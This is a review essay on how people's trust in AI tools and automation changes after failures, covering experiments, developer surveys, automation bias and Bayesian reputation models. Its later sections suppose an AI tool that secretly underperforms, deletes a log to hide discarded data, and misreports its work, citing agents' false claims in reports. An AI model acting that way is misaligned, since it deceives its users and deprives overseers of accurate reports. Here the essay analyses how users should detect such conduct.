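Few experiments measure the effect of one success and one failure on the same people. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) did this with a robot that delivered construction materials. Trust was 65.3 points after participants had read a short document about the robot. It rose to 76.5 when the robot completed a delivery and fell to 57.0 when it failed at the next attempt. The 19.5-point drop was about 1.7 times the earlier gain and left trust lower than it had been before the first delivery. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust also fell sharply after a single breach by a robot, and participants who received no explanation had regained only part of the lost trust by the end.

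In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) question whether findings about older, simpler algorithms carry over to generative AI. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules gave them no reason to bid more or less than they thought a chance was worth.

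The average bid fell gradually, from 27 cents after one error in ten to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool had kept performing as it did in the demonstration, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Its value therefore fell by 20 cents, while bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, which may be why they bid so little even after one error. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. Every participant saw at least one error, so the experiment cannot show how much the first error lowers bids.

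The most detailed evidence on language models comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, which was really GPT-4.5 instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. After each conversation, the students gave a new answer and learned the correct one.

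Among students who disagreed with it, the model that was always right persuaded 80% in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. The share fell from 77% to 54% for the model that was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% for the one that was always wrong. Trust was high from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to begin wary and gain trust as the model proved itself. A bad record reduced trust more than a good record raised it, partly because a model that already persuades 80% of people has little room to improve.

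Their fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, allows a rough estimate of how many right answers make up for one wrong answer. In a group with no experience of the model, GPT-5 persuaded 74% of the people it disagreed with. It persuaded 90% after four right answers and 55% after two right and two wrong answers. The odds of persuasion (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 2.8 with no experience, 9 after the perfect record and 1.2 after the mixed one.

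If every right answer multiplies the odds by the same number and every wrong answer divides them by another, the figures imply that those numbers are about 1.3 and 2. It would then take two or three right answers to make up for a wrong one. This estimate is fragile, because the groups were small and the order of the answers may matter. Jones and colleagues found no significant gain from the perfect record in the test they had planned in advance, which used a higher starting level of 83%.

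Some participants in the fourth experiment had a human advisor instead. Humans with a perfect record persuaded 51% of people and those with a mixed record persuaded 45%, a difference that may be due to chance. The mixed record thus reduced the language model's persuasiveness far more than the humans', as Dietvorst and colleagues' theory predicts. But the model with the mixed record still persuaded 55% of people, more than the human advisors did, so the loss of trust did not lead people to prefer the human.

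All these losses depended on people learning that the model had been wrong. Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 128 students had the same kind of conversations but never learned the correct answers. In the last conversation, the model persuaded 90% of them if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong.

At the end of a third experiment, the model argued against a correct answer that students felt sure of. Among students who had received feedback on the earlier questions, 67% abandoned their answer if the model had been right on those questions, and 21% did if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. The pump engineer's only feedback on her fatigue analysis was the crack that appeared in the fourth year.

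People react differently to finding out about errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed users about the effect of hallucinations, which are false statements a language model presents as fact. Of those who answered, 49% reported no change in trust, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group described a gradual decline. Others had not known about hallucinations before and probably lost trust during the survey itself, apparently after seeing just one example. Surveys of users may understate the harm, because people who have given up on a tool are less likely to take part.

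### How far the loss spreads

A loss of trust can also spread to tasks on which the AI has not failed. Dhuliawala and colleagues repeated their betting experiment with a mix of trivia and mathematics questions, and made the AI confidently wrong on only one of the two types. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, even though the AI had behaved normally there.

Some of this caution is sensible, because the same program produced both kinds of answers. But AI models can be much better at some tasks than others, as Laban and colleagues' editing test showed. An engineer who stops trusting a model with code because it ruined a parts list gives up help she could have used.

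A bad experience with one product can also reduce trust in products from other makers. In the studies covered by *Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging*, good experiences mostly raised older adults' trust in the same brand or type of device, while bad ones more readily affected their trust in other technologies. One participant was reluctant to trust an iPad because of trouble with technology at work. If technical users react the same way, a company that loses their trust also harms its competitors, who would gain little if it earned that trust instead. However, the review concerns older people and everyday devices, and engineers may be better at telling one product's faults from another's.

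### Ratings, small stakes and short sessions

Much of this evidence comes from ratings of imagined events or from games played for small sums. Slovic's students rated events at an imagined plant, and people often misjudge how they would react to events they have not experienced. Ratings can also change while behaviour stays the same. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in a language model's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. Its 26 participants reported less trust in the model than when they used an ordinary interface, but they did not rely on the model significantly less. A test this small could have missed a modest change in reliance.

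This objection applies less to the experiments with machines, because most of them measured what people did. Participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues gave up likely earnings, and students in the work by Jones and colleagues changed their answers. The stakes were still low, at most $10 in bonuses in one case and a few cents per question in others.

Higher stakes could make the effect of a failure larger or smaller. An engineer with a lot to lose from an undetected error has more reason to start checking after a failure than a student in an experiment does. But she may keep relying on the tool because she has a deadline and no better option, while the student loses a few dollars at most by ignoring the AI's advice.

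The experiments were also short. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that people outside the laboratory often leave long gaps between uses, which may weaken the feelings that a failure causes. One study of a real disaster suggests that even a very bad event can have a limited effect. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident and questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear plants had grown, but only modestly. However, the survey measured support for nuclear power, not trust in the people who ran it, and the reactor that exploded was in another country.

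## The view that trust outlasts failures

The modest shift in opinion after Chernobyl fits a second body of research, in which people mostly keep the trust or distrust they already have. Some experiments with AI had similar results. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, one confidently wrong answer made little difference to participants' bets. GPT-5 still persuaded most people in Jones and colleagues' work after giving two wrong answers out of four.

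A user who has checked many results has good reason to react mildly to one more error. If the pump engineer has found four errors in 500 checked results, she estimates an error rate of 0.8%, and an error in the next result raises her estimate only to 1%. In the earlier example, when she had checked only 100 results, one more error doubled her estimate.

### How earlier opinions shape the reading of news

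In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) used a questionnaire about genetically modified food to test whether trust is fragile or lasting. Among the 396 respondents in Britain, bad events affected trust more than good ones, as in Slovic's study. This could mean that bad news carries more weight with everybody. But British opinion leaned against such food, so the result could also have come from opponents accepting the news that suited them and discounting the rest.

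Poortinga and Pidgeon compared people with different attitudes to genetically modified food. Those who were clearly for or against it mostly interpreted events to fit their existing opinion, while those in the middle still gave bad events more weight than good ones. The asymmetry principle may therefore describe undecided people better than people who have made up their minds. If the same is true of AI tools, a failure in the first week will reduce trust more than the same failure after a year of good results.

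Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, ran two surveys about the nuclear power and food supply industries. People who distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. This is partly unsurprising, since people who start with less trust usually end with less. How people judged the news itself is better evidence. In the nuclear power survey, people with little trust in the industry saw both good and bad news as less positive than trusting people did. They also found bad news more informative than good news, and more informative than trusting people found it.

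Other evidence is mixed. For *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, Conchie and Burns (2008) surveyed 393 student nurses about how risks were managed at work, and some of their results supported the asymmetry principle. In Eurobarometer, a regular European Union opinion survey, British trust in the managers of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, during a run of bad news. It then rose sharply by 2002, although under the asymmetry principle it should have recovered slowly.

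All these studies are about institutions that most people know only from the news. Someone who distrusts the news can dismiss a report about a power plant as biased, but an engineer who finds an error in her own results cannot dismiss the error that way. She can still blame something other than the tool, since the error may come from an unclear request, faulty data or a mistake in the check.

People tend to resolve such doubts in favour of what they already think. *Public perception of risk* points out that experience is usually selective and incomplete, and that people tend to interpret it as consistent with their earlier beliefs. Asking friends may not correct this, because friends tend to share their attitudes.

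Continuing to trust a tool after an apparent failure can be rational. Suppose a colleague who makes mistakes in 5% of hand calculations rechecks one of the tool's results and gets a different number, and nobody can settle who is right. An engineer who believes the tool is wrong 1% of the time should put the chance that the tool is at fault at about one in six, while an engineer who believes it is wrong 20% of the time should put that chance at about five in six. Both reason correctly, even though one blames the colleague and the other blames the tool.

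The trusting engineer goes wrong only if she then forgets the disagreement. Suppose she was 90% sure that the tool errs 1% of the time, but thought there was a 10% chance that it errs 20% of the time. A disagreement with the colleague is about four times as likely at the higher error rate, so it should raise her estimate of that chance from 10% to about 30%. If she decides that the colleague slipped up and thinks no more about it, her estimate stays at 10%, and it can stay there through many more disagreements.

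### Automation bias and complacency

If trust survives failures this easily, users may trust a tool more than it deserves. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished between misuse of automation, or relying on it too much, and disuse, or neglecting it. Disuse often follows false alarms, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies these ideas to language models that use other programs to find security flaws in code.

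Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. If the pump engineer ordered the 6 mm steel even though a colleague had questioned the estimate, she would be following wrong advice, which is called an error of commission. If she overlooked the start-up shocks because the program didn't warn her about them, that would be an error of omission.

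Complacency means watching a machine too little because it usually works. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey that covered aviation, medicine and the military, and explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. People cannot watch everything, so it makes sense to watch a reliable machine less than an unreliable one, but they may watch it less than its real failure rate justifies.

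The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives other reasons why people follow wrong advice. They may miss signs of an error, prefer mental shortcuts or believe that the system's judgement is better than their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, similarly cites Lee and Moray's finding that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. An engineer working outside her specialty may trust an AI tool more than her own judgement for this reason.

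One way to measure automation bias is to count how often people give up a right answer after a machine gives them a wrong one. In a study by Jones and colleagues, many students gave up right answers in this way, even when they had felt sure of them.

Professionals make such errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard breast cancer screening scale. With each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

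| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm somewhat, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column. The product was also imaginary, and hospitals would probably not keep one that was wrong in 30% of cases.

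*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a similar study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, presumably meaning the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. Wrong advice significantly lowered accuracy from its starting level. Junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often than others, and people in general defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check.

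Explanations do not reliably protect against this. According to the same paper, they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Ahn and colleagues gave some of their speed-dating participants explanations of the AI's predictions, but these had no robust effect on trust. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

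### Trials with language models

Language models might make automation bias worse because they present their advice in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but notes that none of the studies it covers tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used a recent language model to make diagnoses showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

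Other trials suggest that doctors use language models too little, or at least do not copy their answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which found signs of over-reliance, cites an earlier randomised study of written cases. In that study, physicians with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 performed well on its own. This may be because some of those with access rejected good advice.

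*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. If doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should differ from those of doctors who worked without it. Using statistical classification, the researchers could tell the two sets of notes apart little better than chance, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests, treatment plans or two other parts of the notes. However, copying would leave little trace if the chatbot mostly reached the same conclusions as the doctors would have, and the comparison does not show how doctors would treat a wrong assessment.

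Whether a study finds automation bias seems to depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants, who earn more by finishing quickly than by checking, on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias or none. An engineer who signs off a drawing is more like those experts, though the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were also experts and still showed the bias.

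The trials with professionals come mostly from medicine, and the results may not carry over to programming, because a programmer can run code to see whether it works, while a radiologist has no quick way to test a rating. The medical results may be a better guide for work like the pump engineer's analysis, which can't be tested quickly either.

These trials measured whether people followed bad advice that they had not recognised as bad, but not how they would have treated the tool after learning of its errors. People who showed strong automation bias could still have lost trust sharply once they knew.

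### How silent errors keep trust high

A user who never sees a tool's errors can keep too much trust in it without being biased, like the students in Jones and colleagues' second experiment who never learned the correct answers. Ahn and colleagues cite Lu and Yin's related finding that people with little feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them. This means a silent error can raise trust. If the pump engineer had expected a bracket of that size to last about 20 years, an estimate of 22 would have reassured her about the tool.

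The effect can also lead a user to trust the less accurate of two tools more. Suppose Tool A gives a wrong result in 2% of tasks and an engineer notices half of its errors. Tool B is wrong in 5% of tasks, but its errors look so plausible that she notices only one in ten. After 1,000 tasks with each tool, she has seen ten errors from Tool A and five from Tool B. She will trust Tool B more, although it is wrong two and a half times as often, and further use will make her more certain of this wrong ranking.

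A decline in quality can go unnoticed for the same reason. If Tool A's error rate doubled to 4% while the share of errors she noticed fell from a half to a quarter, she would still notice ten errors in every 1,000 tasks. To detect the decline, she would need to know what share of the errors she notices, and she cannot learn that from ordinary use.

Long-lasting trust in an AI tool is weak evidence that trust outlasts failures, because many of the users who trust the tool may not know that it has failed them. The asymmetry principle applies when they find out.

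### Developers' stated trust and their use of AI

Programmers discover many errors because code often fails when they run it. Surveys have tracked their opinions for several years, and Stack Overflow began asking about AI tools in 2023. The table combines figures from Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025).

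| Year | Use AI tools | Use them or plan to | Trust their accuracy | View them favourably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | – | – | over 70% |
| 2024 | 62% | 76% | 43% | over 70% |
| 2025 | 79% | 84% | 33% | 60% |

Use of AI tools rose by 17 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, while trust in them fell by 10. In 2025, 79% of respondents used the tools and 46% actively distrusted their accuracy, so at least 24% did both, assuming that nearly the same people answered both questions.

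These developers knew that AI output can look right and still be wrong. In the 2025 survey, the most common frustration, cited by 66%, was AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". @IT reported that 61% of respondents to Sonar's survey agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but is unreliable.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announced that trust had leapt from 31% to more than 87%. This compares answers to two different questions. In 2025 respondents said how far they trusted the tools' accuracy, and 33% of them, not 31%, expressed trust. In 2026 they chose from a list of conditions under which they trusted the output:

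| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow counted developers as trusting AI output if they trusted it under any condition. But a developer who trusts only output she can easily verify is mostly relying on her own checks. Someone who chose that answer in 2026 could well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 with the same opinion. The 6.6% who would trust AI with important decisions is the more relevant figure for high-stakes work, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

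A change in question wording also affects the figures on use. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% of respondents in 2026 did not use AI tools, which leaves about 83% who did. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow used to ask about the development process and now asks about the respondent's role at work. The share with favourable views was 62%, close to the previous year's 60%. @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) describes adoption as close to saturation, with developers adapting to the tools.

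Developers also limit where they use AI. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% use it to write code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which customers depend on. This looks like the task-specific trust that Lee and See recommend. It is only a partial safeguard, because code that AI wrote for other tasks can still end up in production.

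A 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software, drew answers from 28,945 developers. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports that 96% of employed developers used at least one AI tool at work. Yet 58% of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing AI output, and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it. People who work this way rely on the tool more for a first draft than for a correct result.

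The same survey found that less experienced developers thought more highly of AI code. Among those with one or two years' experience, 60% considered AI solutions better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. The beginners may be right, since they write worse code, but they will also miss more of the AI's errors.

These surveys show that many people use tools whose accuracy they do not trust. They do not show that trust survives failures, and the fall between 2024 and 2025 suggests that errors may have reduced it. The respondents are also different volunteers each year, so the surveys cannot show whether anyone lost trust and kept using the tools. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports a smaller survey in which lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI for 47% of weekly users but only 38% of daily users. Perhaps frequent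 use builds trust, or people who lose trust use the tools less.

### Use without trust

Those who think trust is fragile can reply that people keep using a tool they distrust because they have no good alternative. Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) quotes Marc Backes, a software engineer who finds programming with AI less fulfilling than writing code himself. His manager does not push him to use it, but he expects to be "left behind" if he doesn't keep up. He is one person, and his complaint is about enjoyment rather than errors, but the same pressure could keep a developer using a tool after it had given her bad results.

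She may also stay because the tool saves her time even when she checks everything, as it did for the engineer whose estimate of the error rate doubled. A user like this is no longer willing to accept unchecked results, but a survey would still count her as a daily user.

The reply is stronger for AI tools in general than for any one of them. @IT reports that 75% of respondents to the relevant question in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey used Anthropic's models and 74% used OpenAI's, so at least 49% used both. A developer who loses trust in one company's model can switch to the other's without changing the total number of AI users. Whether users left Claude after its quality fell in 2026 is therefore a better test of whether trust outlasts failures than the number of developers who use AI.

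Lack of alternatives cannot explain the results of the experiments, because participants could always rely on their own judgement. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists could have ignored the suggestions, and Jones and colleagues' students could have kept their first answers. The students who received feedback also knew that the model had been wrong. Yet in the last conversation, a model that had been wrong every time persuaded about a third of the students who disagreed with it. This is some of the best evidence that trust can outlast known failures, though the model had been more persuasive at the start. The questions were also hard, so some students may have changed their answers because they found the argument convincing or doubted their own reasoning, without trusting the model.

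## The view that the loss depends on what the failure reveals

The students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment learned that a language model had been wrong. The researchers had told it to argue for wrong answers, but the students had no reason to suspect that it was wrong on purpose. On a third view of trust, that suspicion would have mattered more than the errors themselves.

An ability failure shows that the tool or its maker could not do the task, while an integrity failure shows that one of them was dishonest or chose to hold back. Both can leave the pump engineer with the same cracked bracket, but she can infer different things from each about the rest of the tool's work. If this view is right, someone who reasons correctly and has no bias towards bad news can lose most of her trust after one failure and almost none after another.

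### What counting alone predicts

Suppose the engineer treats an AI tool as a machine with a fixed error rate that she does not know. Before she uses it, she considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, a starting point that statisticians call a Beta(1,1) prior. The error rate she should expect is then

(errors so far + 1) ÷ (results so far + 2).

With no results, this gives 50%. After 1,000 results she has confirmed as right, it gives 1 ÷ 1,002, or 0.10%. If the next result is wrong, it gives 2 ÷ 1,003, or 0.20%. She then needs about 1,000 more right results to bring the estimate back to 0.10%.

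One more right result would have lowered her estimate by about 0.0001 percentage points. The error raised it by about 0.1 points, a thousand times as much, although she gave every result the same weight. The error had a larger effect because she thought it was so unlikely. If she had expected the tool to fail half the time, an error and a success would have moved her estimate equally far. If she had expected it to fail 90% of the time, one success would have raised her trust as much as nine failures would have lowered it.

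The effect of an error also depends on when it happens:

| Right results before the error | Expected error rate before | Expected error rate after | Right results needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 15.4% | 11 |
| 100 | 0.98% | 1.94% | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 1,001 |

An error after a long good record raises the estimated error rate by fewer percentage points than an early error does, but the estimate then takes longer to return to its previous level.

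Counting may explain some of the asymmetry in the experiments. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, people gave in to GPT-5 in 74% of disagreements before they had any experience of it. If that is roughly how often they expected it to be right, a wrong answer should have counted about 2.8 times as much as a right one (0.74 ÷ 0.26). The results implied that it took two or three right answers to make up for a wrong one. The match may be a coincidence, because people can give in to a good argument without thinking the model is usually right.

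The rise from 0.10% to 0.20% should change what the engineer does only if an undetected error would waste enough time. In the earlier checking example, an undetected error wasted 40 hours and checking saved time on average only above an error rate of 1.6%, so she still should not check. If an undetected error wastes 400 hours, the threshold is 0.16%, and this one error is enough to justify checking every result until she has seen about 280 more correct ones.

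The doubling depends on her prior. If other people's tests had convinced her that the error rate was about 1%, as firmly as if she had seen ten errors in 1,000 results herself, she would expect a rate of 0.50% after 1,000 correct results of her own. One error would raise that only to 0.55%, and about 200 more correct results would bring it back down. This is another way that someone can keep trusting a tool after a failure without being biased.

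She should also count only results that are evidence about the tool she is using now. If the maker replaced the model 100 results ago, and the old model's record is no guide to the new one, an error raises her estimate from 0.98% to 1.94%. That is enough to justify checks even when an error would waste only 40 hours.

### A tool that may be holding back

Counting errors assumes that every error is an honest mistake. Suppose instead that the tool may be one of two types. An honest tool always does its best but still makes mistakes. The other type secretly holds back on some tasks because of its training, a decision by its developer or interference by an outsider. The engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that her tool is the second type.

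One day the agent deletes the log that would have shown which vibration readings it discarded. Suppose half of the tools that hold back would do something like this in the time she has used hers. She can update her belief with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the act if the tool is holding back ÷ chance of the act if it is honest).

Her old odds that the tool is holding back are 1 to 99. If only one honest tool in 1,000 would delete the log by accident, she multiplies those odds by 500 and gets 500 to 99, a chance of about 83%. If one honest tool in 20 would do it, perhaps because agents often clean up temporary files, she multiplies them by only 10, and the chance is about 9%.

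The table shows the results for other accident rates and other starting beliefs.

| Honest tools that do it by accident | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 1% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1% | 9% | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 34% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 83% | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% | 98% | 99.6% |

The starting belief matters as much as the accident rate in this calculation, but her starting belief is much the same for every incident, while the accident rate can differ a thousandfold between a badly chosen filter and a forged test result. How she should react therefore depends almost entirely on whether an accident could explain the act. The assumption that half of the tools that hold back would delete the log matters less. If all of them would, the 83% would rise only to 91%.

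Current AI tools misreport their work so often that a false report is weak evidence of a hidden purpose. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of the agent reports they examined. If the engineer starts with a 1% suspicion that her tool is deliberately holding back, one such claim raises it only to 1.3%, assuming that honest tools make these claims in 37% of reports and tools that hold back make them in 50%. The claim is still strong evidence that she should not rely on the tool's reports. As honest tools make fewer false claims, a false claim will become stronger evidence of a hidden purpose.

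Small suspicions can add up. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that a tool is dishonest, and that half of dishonest tools but only one honest tool in 20 would do each of several suspicious things. The first act raises her estimate to 9%, the second to about 50% and the third to 91%. This holds only if an honest tool's accidents are independent. If one bug makes the tool delete its log every Monday, the second deletion adds little evidence to the first.

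### Why a good record stops helping

When the engineer was only counting failures, she could weigh 1,000 good results against one failure. Those results don't help her judge whether the tool hides its failures, because a tool that did would have produced results that looked just as good. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely from either kind of tool leaves the odds unchanged. She began with a 1% suspicion that the tool hides failures, and after 1,000 good-looking results it should still be 1%.

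Her record does help if her checks can find some of the hidden errors, but the quality of the checks matters much more than the length of the record. Suppose a tool that holds back spoils 2% of its results, while an honest tool never makes this kind of error. If her checks would find every spoiled result, 1,000 clean checks would practically rule out that the tool is holding back. If they would find only one spoiled result in 50, the same record would lower her suspicion only from 1% to about 0.7%.

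A suspicious act also changes what she should think of her earlier work. If her checks cannot catch any spoiled results, she should expect about 17 of her 1,000 old results to be wrong when the chance that the tool is holding back is 83%, and about two when it is 9%. More good-looking results will not restore her trust, because both types of tool would produce them. She needs evidence that would differ between the two types, such as an inspection of the agent's records by someone who knows where to look.

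She does not have to be sure that a tool is dishonest before she stops using it. Suppose the tool saves her three hours per task, a dishonest tool spoils 2% of results, and each spoiled result wastes 400 hours. A dishonest tool would then waste eight hours per task on average. If she thinks there is a 9% chance that the tool is dishonest, her expected loss is about 0.7 hours per task, which is less than the three hours it saves, so she should keep it. At 83%, the expected loss is 6.7 hours and she should drop it. If each spoiled result wastes 4,000 hours, as it might in a drug trial, even a 9% chance is enough reason to drop it.

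### Reputation in economic models

Economists have studied the closely related problem of why a company would behave well, or toughly, only to build a reputation. Their standard example is a chain store with branches in many towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain either starts a price war or gives way, and the price war costs it more.

In Reinhard Selten's original version, everybody knows what the price war costs. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten, so it gives way. Rivals expect this, so a price war in the second-to-last town would frighten nobody, and the chain gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights.

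Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small amount of doubt about the players' payoffs. Suppose rivals think there is a 1% chance that the chain is tough and prefers price wars. An ordinary chain is then willing to fight in the early towns, because giving way even once would show that it is not tough. If a rival would lose as much in a price war as it would gain if the chain gave way, that 1% chance keeps rivals out of the first 94 of 100 towns. *Predation, reputation, and entry deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) also explains price wars as a way to discourage later rivals.

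The four economists together built a similar model of cooperation. The textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993) describes a few players who can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. These players have little direct influence, but they matter because many others pretend to be like them.

In all these models, good behaviour is weak evidence of character when everyone has a reason to behave well. A price war in an early town leaves rivals' belief that the chain is tough at 1%, since an ordinary chain would have fought too. Giving way once destroys the reputation, because a tough chain never gives way, even by accident. This is the two-type example with an accident rate of zero.

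A company that sells an AI tool has a similar reason to behave well. Suppose it could save $2 million a month by quietly giving customers a cheaper model, but would lose $50 million in business if they found out. Honesty pays if the chance of discovery is above 4% a month, whatever the managers' principles. A customer can therefore depend on a company she does not think especially honest, provided somebody is likely to catch it cheating. But a valuable reputation protects customers less when cheating is harder to see. Rivals in the chain-store game see every move, while customers may not notice a small drop in answer quality.

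### Why one dishonest act says more than one honest act

Ordinary people may already reason somewhat like this. In 1979 the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that people make different assumptions about honesty and skill. They expect an honest person to nearly always act honestly, but a dishonest person to act honestly whenever it suits him. They therefore learn much more about a person's honesty from a dishonest act than from an honest one.

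Suppose honest people act honestly 99% of the time and dishonest people 80% of the time. One dishonest act multiplies the odds that someone is dishonest by 20, and it takes about 14 honest acts to cancel it out.

People assume nearly the opposite about skill. A skilled engineer can do badly because she is tired or careless, but an unskilled one can hardly ever solve a hard problem. If skilled people solve a certain problem 60% of the time and unskilled people 2% of the time, solving it multiplies the odds that someone is skilled by 30, while failing divides them by only about 2.5. A tool that solves a hard problem can therefore gain a lot of trust in its ability at once, and lose only some of it by failing at the next one.

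Failure at an easy task should reduce trust more than failure at a hard one, because a skilled person would rarely fail at an easy task. But Anthis and colleagues found that AI tools' errors on easy diagrams did not lower people's bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. Perhaps people have learned that what is easy for them can be hard for an AI tool.

Later research supports the part about honesty. Eiser and White cite a 1986 study by Myron Rothbart and Bernadette Park, in which favourable traits such as honesty took more examples to confirm, and fewer to disprove, than unfavourable ones. But they also quote John Skowronski and Donal Carlston's point that someone who once stole money is probably dishonest but may still be an honest person.

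Slovic's news items about a nuclear plant include a rough comparison of the two kinds of failure. Poor record keeping and falsification both leave the plant with unreliable records, but only falsification is dishonest. Falsified records damaged trust more than any other item, while poor record keeping ranked only eighth. However, drunkenness on the job did more damage than a cover-up, so people evidently care about more than honesty when a failure could kill them.

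### Errors that managers admitted or concealed

Many experiments that directly compare ability failures with integrity failures are about whether apologies and denials repair trust. Eiser and White describe an experiment that comes close to comparing the failures themselves. They borrowed four terms from research on how people detect faint signals. A manager can raise the alarm about a real danger (a hit), overlook a real danger (a miss), raise the alarm when there is no danger (a false alarm), or correctly say there is none (an all-clear).

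They described two versions of each of these four outcomes at a nuclear plant, one in which the managers were open about it and one in which they were not. In the open version of the miss, the managers admitted in a press statement that they had been wrong to ignore signs of corrosion in a tank, which then released poison into the environment. In the concealed version of the false alarm, the managers evacuated employees because of a suspected fire but did not inform local residents. All 64 participants rated how each of the eight events would change their trust in the plant's managers.

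On average, open managers gained 0.22 points of trust and secretive ones lost 0.80. Whether the managers' judgement had been right made much less difference. Right decisions lowered trust by 0.19 points and wrong ones by 0.39, a gap small enough to be due to chance. An open false alarm raised trust more than an open hit did. Trust fell heavily only after a concealed miss, and it fell much less when the managers admitted the miss.

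This experiment fits the third view better than any other evidence on news about nuclear plants. If bad news simply affected trust more than good news, the admitted miss should also have reduced trust a lot, since it led to a toxic release. But the managers' openness included an admission of fault, so the experiment does not separate the effect of honesty from the effect of apologising. The events were also imaginary, participants saw only one event at a time from each manager, and Eiser and White called the results preliminary. They expected people to tolerate a single false alarm but not a long series of them.

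If users judge AI tools the same way, an agent would gain trust by warning the pump engineer about a suspicious sensor, even if the sensor turned out to be fine. It would lose the most trust by finding a problem with the readings and leaving it out of its report. An agent that missed the problem would do the same damage to her bracket, but she would have less reason to doubt what it told her about other jobs.

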